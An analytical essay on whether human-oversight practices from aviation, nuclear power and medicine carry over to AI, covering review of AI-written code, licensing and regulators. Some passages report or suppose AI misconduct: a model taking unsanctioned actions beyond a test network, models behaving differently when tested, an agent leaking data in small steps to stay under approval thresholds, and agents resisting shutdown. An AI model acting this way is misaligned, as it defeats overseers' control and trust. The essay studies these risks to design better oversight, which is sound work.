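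The evidence is weakest for legal protection and personal licences. American law forbids employers to punish nuclear and airline workers for raising safety concerns, but workers can usually invoke that protection only after an employer has retaliated. The protection is probably necessary, since few people will stop work if they expect to lose their jobs, but good studies of how much it changes their behaviour are scarce.

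A licence gives its holder a reason to refuse that an employer has to take seriously. It works only if she is more likely to lose her licence by complying than to lose her job by refusing. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators with personal licences had been sleeping on duty. The Cigna employees who signed claim denials in bulk also held licences, as doctors.

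### Sign-off on AI-written code

AI coding agents have put software teams under similar pressure by writing changes faster than people can read them. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its engineers' code output grew by 200% in a year and review became a bottleneck. Customers told the company that reviewers were skimming many changes instead of reading them closely.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, which suggests that organisations often keep the approval step even as it becomes a weaker check. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it joins the shared codebase, but only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change might affect the rest of the system. Only 22% worked for organisations that track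 how many defects get past review. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in making human review look overstretched.

Amazon has added approvals after outages, but accounts differ on what it required. In December 2025, a cloud service that Amazon customers use to track their costs went down in one region. According to The Stack, an employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon blamed user error in setting access controls, not AI, but still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

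In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages, one lasting about six hours. The Financial Times then reported, according to The Decoder, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. It also said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal page, and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

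However, Business Insider obtained internal Amazon documents announcing "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems, NDTV reports. The measures included more documentation and additional approvals. They were part of a temporary 90-day "code safety reset" described in The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. These accounts may be partly compatible, since a rule requiring extra approval for every change to a critical system would cover AI-assisted changes without singling them out. It is unclear whether any of the extra approvals outlasted the 90 days. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. This creates pressure to drop the extra approvals, because each one takes up a remaining employee's time.

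Anthropic's Claude Code team has deliberately reduced human approval of code changes. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) says the team wants most changes to need at most one person, who can be whoever wrote the change. AI agents review each change, and a classifier decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the code always require a person. The team tracks how often it has to reverse changes or deal with incidents, and treats an increase as a sign that it has cut human review too far.

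Between June and September 2026, the number of changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, and a team that measures the effect of removing a check is in a much better position than one that lets the check gradually lapse. But if changes exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, total reversals would still rise by 20%. The reversal figures also include only the mistakes that somebody notices, and a security hole could go unnoticed for a year. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team accepts that nobody has a complete mental model of the code. This could make it harder to restore full human review later.

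### Predicting which roles will last

Suppose a retailer requires a senior engineer to approve AI-written changes to its payment software. She receives 60 changes a day on top of her own work. Approving takes one click, while refusing means explaining the delay to the manager who decides her bonus. Nobody counts her refusals or checks what she approved.

At the bank, she receives five changes a day and has two hours set aside for them. No change goes ahead until its author has shown that it is safe, and she can ask a colleague for a second opinion. Each month another department, which doesn't pay for delays, rechecks some of her approvals and tells her what she missed.

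The bank's rule is much more likely to still be effective a year later, although the two rules may have identical wording. The most important difference is probably how much time and effort a careful decision takes her, because easy shortcuts appear in nearly all of these cases, from the doctors' clicks to the barcodes on the doorframes. Quick feedback from someone outside the team comes next, and has the strongest experimental support. Seniority, a licence or a more strongly worded rule would be poor substitutes. If the bank doubles the number of changes without giving her more time, its rule will probably start to lose its effect like the retailer's.

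## What carries over to AI and what does not

A rule that works in a control room may fail when a company applies it to AI, even if the company gives its reviewers enough time and doesn't punish them for refusing. Anyone who expects the practices of aviation, nuclear power and medicine to work for AI is relying on seven premises:

1. People can specify in advance which outcomes are harmful, and the system has a safe state.
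2. The system in use is still the one that somebody approved.
3. It makes few enough decisions, or makes them slowly enough, for people to review.
4. The overseer can judge those decisions independently.
5. The human and the machine fail for different reasons.
6. The machine does not behave differently because somebody is watching it.
7. An outside body can license the system, inspect it and stop it.

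Airliners and reactors only partly satisfy these conditions, and AI systems differ too much for one answer to fit all of them. For example, a hospital program might mark suspected bleeding on brain scans that a radiologist also reads, while an office agent might answer a small company's email, pay its invoices, update its website and get new kinds of tasks from the staff every week.

### Specifying the harm and the safe state

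Nuclear engineers can describe what they want to prevent, such as a melted core, and the state they want to reach, a reactor that has shut down and still has cooling. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but its designers can at least say when each automatic function is safe to use. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of autoland, which lands an airliner automatically and which pilots may not use beyond set limits, such as a maximum crosswind. The paper, whose writers include eye doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, contrasts this with large language models, which can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. It leaves open whether engineers can give such models equally clear boundaries.

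The brain-scan program is similar to autoland. It can miss a bleed or mark one that isn't there. Its manufacturer can list the scanners and patients it suits, and the hospital can switch it off and let radiologists read the scans as they did before. The office agent has no such list. Forwarding a contract may be what the manager asked for or a serious leak, depending on who receives it.

A capable AI agent can stray far from its task even when the task defines success precisely. In one test, the British government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations outside the simulation, according to Anthropic's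 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The conditions were unusual, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary office work.

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An office can't list every harmful email, but it can similarly restrict an AI agent by giving it an account that can't pay a new supplier or delete a backup, whatever prompts the agent to try.

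### Keeping the system that somebody approved

Operators of American nuclear plants may make some changes without asking the NRC, but they need its approval first if, for example, a change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident covered by the safety analysis. This works only if operators assess their changes honestly and completely. Boeing's late changes to MCAS show that a regulator can approve a system without understanding how it has changed.

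Medical device law has already adapted to software that manufacturers keep improving. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The maker of the scan program might propose to retrain it on images from new scanners, on condition that each version still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of 2,000 scans. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker needs no new application to release a version that meets this condition. This seems a good model for narrow AI, although a program can also become less accurate without being changed. Gaube and colleagues list this "model drift" among the problems that make AI harder to oversee. The program's old accuracy figures may no longer apply if a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating much older patients.

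The office agent changes in more ways. The supplier replaces the model, an employee edits the standing instructions, and the accountant connects a new tool. Once she connects the agent to the bank, it can make payments that it could previously only draft, even though the model hasn't changed. Testing may also be too slow. If a company needs three months to test its reviewers with one model, and the supplier replaces the model every two months, the results always describe a system no longer in use.

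### How many decisions people can review

Older industries don't ask people to review every automated decision. Flight computers adjust an airliner's control surfaces many times a second without a pilot approving each adjustment. Engineers and regulators approved the rules the computers follow, and pilots kept authority over the far fewer decisions they could sensibly make, such as whether to land. Policies that demand human control over "AI decisions" often don't distinguish between these two kinds of decisions.

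A radiologist who reads 60 brain scans a day can check every mark the software makes on them, but one person can't check every action of an office AI agent that takes 2,000 a day. Perhaps only three of those actions are large payments or permanent deletions, though, and a manager who spends five minutes on each would need 15 minutes a day.

Requiring a manager's approval only for important actions is probably the most useful way to preserve human approval for agents, but it assumes that harmful actions look important. An agent that sends a customer list to an outsider ten names at a time never takes an action large enough to reach the manager. Catching this requires examining whole sequences of actions, and agents take so many actions that software will have to do most of that work.

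### Human and AI performance together

A pilot who doubts the autopilot can check its altitude against a separate instrument, and reactor operators can make similar checks using the independent displays that the NRC requires. People overseeing AI often have to judge its answer without such a check, and experiments give some idea of how well they do this.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments fairly closely resemble the approval role.

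The combination tended to gain when the human was the better of the two and to lose when the AI was. One set of experiments shows this neatly, because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were not good at it, and they overruled the AI in the wrong cases. A company that compared only their accuracy without the AI (55%) and with it (69%) would see an improvement, although the AI was more accurate by itself.

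Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments on generative AI. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, the combination still scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone, even though the AI had improved.

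The results vary a lot between experiments, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, but two separate bodies of evidence agree. In the newer one, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This suggests that having a person recheck the AI's whole answer may be a poor use of their time, though it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

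An overseer may be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either would alone. A manager who wrongly rejects four good decisions in every hundred could still be valuable if she also stops the one that would bankrupt the company. Average accuracy can't rule this out, but anyone relying on her to do so should test whether she would.

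Independent judgement also gets harder as AI improves, because more tasks become like the hotel reviews. The radiologist can examine the scan herself. The office manager can check an invoice by phoning the supplier, but she may be unable to tell whether the agent's changes to the website are secure. For that she needs evidence that doesn't depend on her own skill, such as a separate security test.

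### Making the same mistakes

Suppose the radiologist and the scan program each get 10% of scans wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of scans. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%, because the correlation adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points. Even a colleague who always knew which was right when they disagreed could not get the error rate below 5.5%.

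*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows that if the correlation between a person and an AI system is above a certain threshold, no method of combining their answers and confidence does better than the more accurate of the two alone. In one of the paper's examples, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time can gain from combining their answers if the correlation is 0.4, but probably not if it is 0.8. These figures are rough because the simple formula for the threshold is exact only when both are close to guessing. The result doesn't cover discussion, in which a person and an AI system might reach an answer that neither had at first.

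Engineers in older industries try to keep parts from failing together by using different equipment, with mixed success, as the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa A321 showed. AI systems and their overseers can come to make the same errors in a way that an aircraft's sensors and its pilots cannot. If the scan program learned from radiologists' past diagnoses, it may miss the bleeds that radiologists miss. If the office manager checks the agent's work by reading the agent's own summary, she will miss whatever the summary leaves out, so she would do better to read the bank statement.

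### Behaving differently under test

A relay in a reactor's protection system responds to a test signal as it would to a real one, so a successful test is good evidence of how it will respond in an emergency. But engineers can design a machine to behave differently when it is tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

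The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that some AI models now suspect when they are being tested, and that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A good laboratory result is therefore weaker evidence for a general-purpose agent than for a relay. Auditors of agents need measurements from ordinary use, like those the Volkswagen researchers had.

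### An outside body that can refuse

Aviation regulators can require a company to prove its case before they allow a change. The Star's *Pilot groups raise alarm about the push for one-person cockpits on flights* (2023) reports that some manufacturers and airlines were pressing for single-pilot airliners, and that existing rules would have required manufacturers to show that an accident caused by an incapacitated pilot was essentially impossible. Regulators can also stop something they have already allowed. After the second 737 MAX crash, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days, although the FAA was among the last to act.

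The scan program has a regulator of this kind, since the FDA decides whether it may go on sale and can order a recall. For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This power has two gaps that aviation regulation does not. Nobody outside the company licenses the small office's combination of model, tools and bank access, which determines what the agent can do. And if a developer has published a model for anyone to download, the Commission can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

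### Practices that carry over

The practices that transfer best depend on how an organisation works and don't require anyone to predict everything the machine might do. Even a company with ten employees can name the person who may suspend its AI agent, specify when she may do so and give her a switch that doesn't depend on the agent. It can also test her on realistic cases before relying on her as a safeguard.

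Ong and colleagues describe a "golden rule" that pilots should understand what the automation is doing at all times. If they lose that understanding, they reduce the automation step by step, or disconnect it, until they understand it again. The rule suits AI agents well, because the person doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong. A manager who can't follow what the office agent is doing could first remove its power to pay, then its power to send email, and finally stop it.

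To address lost skills, they also propose that clinicians do a minimum amount of work without AI, train in simulations where the AI fails, and face unannounced "surprise breaks" from it. They point out that hospitals rarely measure how well fully trained doctors perform, so no one can tell whether those doctors' skills are declining. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme is an exception because it regularly tests the people who grade the images.

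The paper presents no new data, and it acknowledges that patients vary far more than aircraft and that aviation has stronger central institutions. Describing AI as a "digital copilot" also gives it too much credit, because a human copilot can lose a licence or die in a crash and software can't. But the training proposals don't depend on that comparison, and a hospital could test them cheaply.

Gaube and colleagues also build on research from aviation and nuclear power, but put less weight on the person at the screen. Their framework includes people who correct single outputs, developers who retrain the system, and a compliance officer who makes sure that the organisation meets its legal duties. In a hospital, that officer could require developers to retrain the system in response to patients' reports. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of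 harm. This standard is demanding because the organisation has to measure both, and they don't show that many organisations can meet it.

### Practices that need changing

Several familiar practices would suit the brain-scan program almost as they stand, but need more work for a general-purpose agent:

| Older practice | Problem with an agent | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a fixed design | The model, tools and instructions keep changing | Approve a set of permissions, and rerun tests after every change |
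| Approve each important decision | There are thousands of actions, and small ones can add up to harm | A person approves plans and irreversible steps, and software screens the rest |
| Take over by hand | Nobody can do the work at the agent's speed | Pause the agent and run a reduced service that staff can manage |
| License operators through one examination | The tasks vary too much | Test overseers on the decisions they will check |
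| Add a second checker | Two people or two models may share blind spots | Give the second checker separate evidence and hide the first answer |
| Test before use | Behaviour in tests may not predict behaviour at work | Audit records of real use, and set limits that hold whatever the model does |

Manual takeover is likely to be the hardest of these to preserve. A hospital that loses the scan program for a day still has radiologists, but an office that has used an agent for two years may no longer employ anyone who knows how to run the payroll. The office therefore has to plan and practise a reduced service while the agent still works, which costs money and brings no visible benefit until the agent fails.

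### Practices that fail

A single failure rate for a general-purpose agent would mean very little. Engineers can say that a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands because each demand is the same kind of event, such as pressure dropping below a limit. Correctly paying 10,000 ordinary invoices is almost no evidence of how an agent will handle its first dispute with a supplier. A company can still measure a failure rate for one defined task, such as paying invoices under €500, but it should not apply that rate to other tasks.

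The aviation precedent supports letting a simple, well-tested rule overrule people, but not a general-purpose agent that chooses for itself when to do so. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, outranks a controller on one narrow question, and a needless climb does little harm. An office could make the same argument for a fixed limit that stops an agent from making any payment above €5,000, even if a hurried manager has approved it. The argument doesn't cover an agent that ignores an order to stop because it has concluded that stopping would hurt the company. Nobody would know how often the agent was right in such disagreements, and the damage could be enormous if it was wrong.

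The pilot in command's general authority doesn't carry over to AI, for a different reason. One sentence can give a pilot "final authority" over a flight because the pilot is on board and the flight ends. A person responsible for thousands of agents that work day and night can't exercise authority that way, however broadly a policy words it. That person needs narrower powers that can be used in routine work, over a list of permissions or a class of payments.

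### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

Some critics think that oversight rules can be harmful as well as ineffective. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies, 23 of them proposed or passed laws, and concluded that most research finds people unable to do what the policies require. He argued that the rules then legitimise algorithms that governments should not be using, because a questionable system looks acceptable once an official has to sign off on its decisions. Washington State, for example, allows public agencies to use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". If the reviewers can't recognise a bad match, this condition makes the software easier to adopt without protecting anyone.

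Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. Agencies could not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or can't be trusted, even with a human overseer.

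This puts the burden of proof in the right place, and it is close to what the NRC already expects before a plant may rely on an operator. The objection is weaker in a cockpit or control room. Green writes mainly about courts, police and welfare offices, where people disagree about the right answer and a wrong one may never be discovered, whereas pilots usually find out quickly. Officials also make mistakes without an algorithm, and Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. So an agency should compare the official alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. If it tests only the two together, it can't tell whether the official is a safeguard.

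### Blame without control

Oversight can also protect the wrong party after an accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Elish compares the human to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. This can happen intentionally or unintentionally, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in business.

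A death in Arizona shows both the strength of this idea and its limits. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the company's own computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was not simply a scapegoat, because she had been looking at her phone for much of the journey. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, and she bore nearly all the criminal blame for failing at it.

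In their December 2025 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA) argue that people who remain accountable for AI-assisted decisions must keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. They warn that unclear liability could lead pilots to choose the action that best protects them legally, even when another would be safer. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what the system showed its operator at any moment, and AI rules could easily include the same requirement.

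The unions go further and say that AI should only ever present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome. They have jobs to protect, and this rule is too broad. If a system warned of a mountain ahead and then offered three ways to avoid it, the pilot would use up the time gained by the warning in choosing between them. The unions' principle about accountability is sounder. A regulator can satisfy it by giving the pilot control or by making the manufacturer answer for actions that the pilot has no time to judge. The second is usually fairer for a fast protective system. An employer who gives an overseer neither control nor protection from blame creates the position that Elish describes.

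### The British call for permanent control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

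Burnham worries mainly about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. A simple principle is an attractive response to that danger because it leaves a company less room to argue that its own system is the exception, and because governments can agree on it before settling the technical details.

The principle that people should always have authority over AI should mean that people decide which systems run, under what limits and for how long. That excludes an agent that resists being switched off or rewrites its own limits. Requiring that a person be able to reverse every action as it happens would also rule out some of the best safety systems in aviation and nuclear power, including control rods that drop before anyone can react. Those systems are still under human authority in the first sense. For example, governments wrote the rule that pilots must follow TCAS, the collision-avoidance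 system, and they can change it.

So far, Burnham has only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. To give people the control Burnham describes, those standards would have to name a body that can order a developer to withdraw a model or halt a training run, state what evidence that body needs, and set how many hours the developer has to comply.
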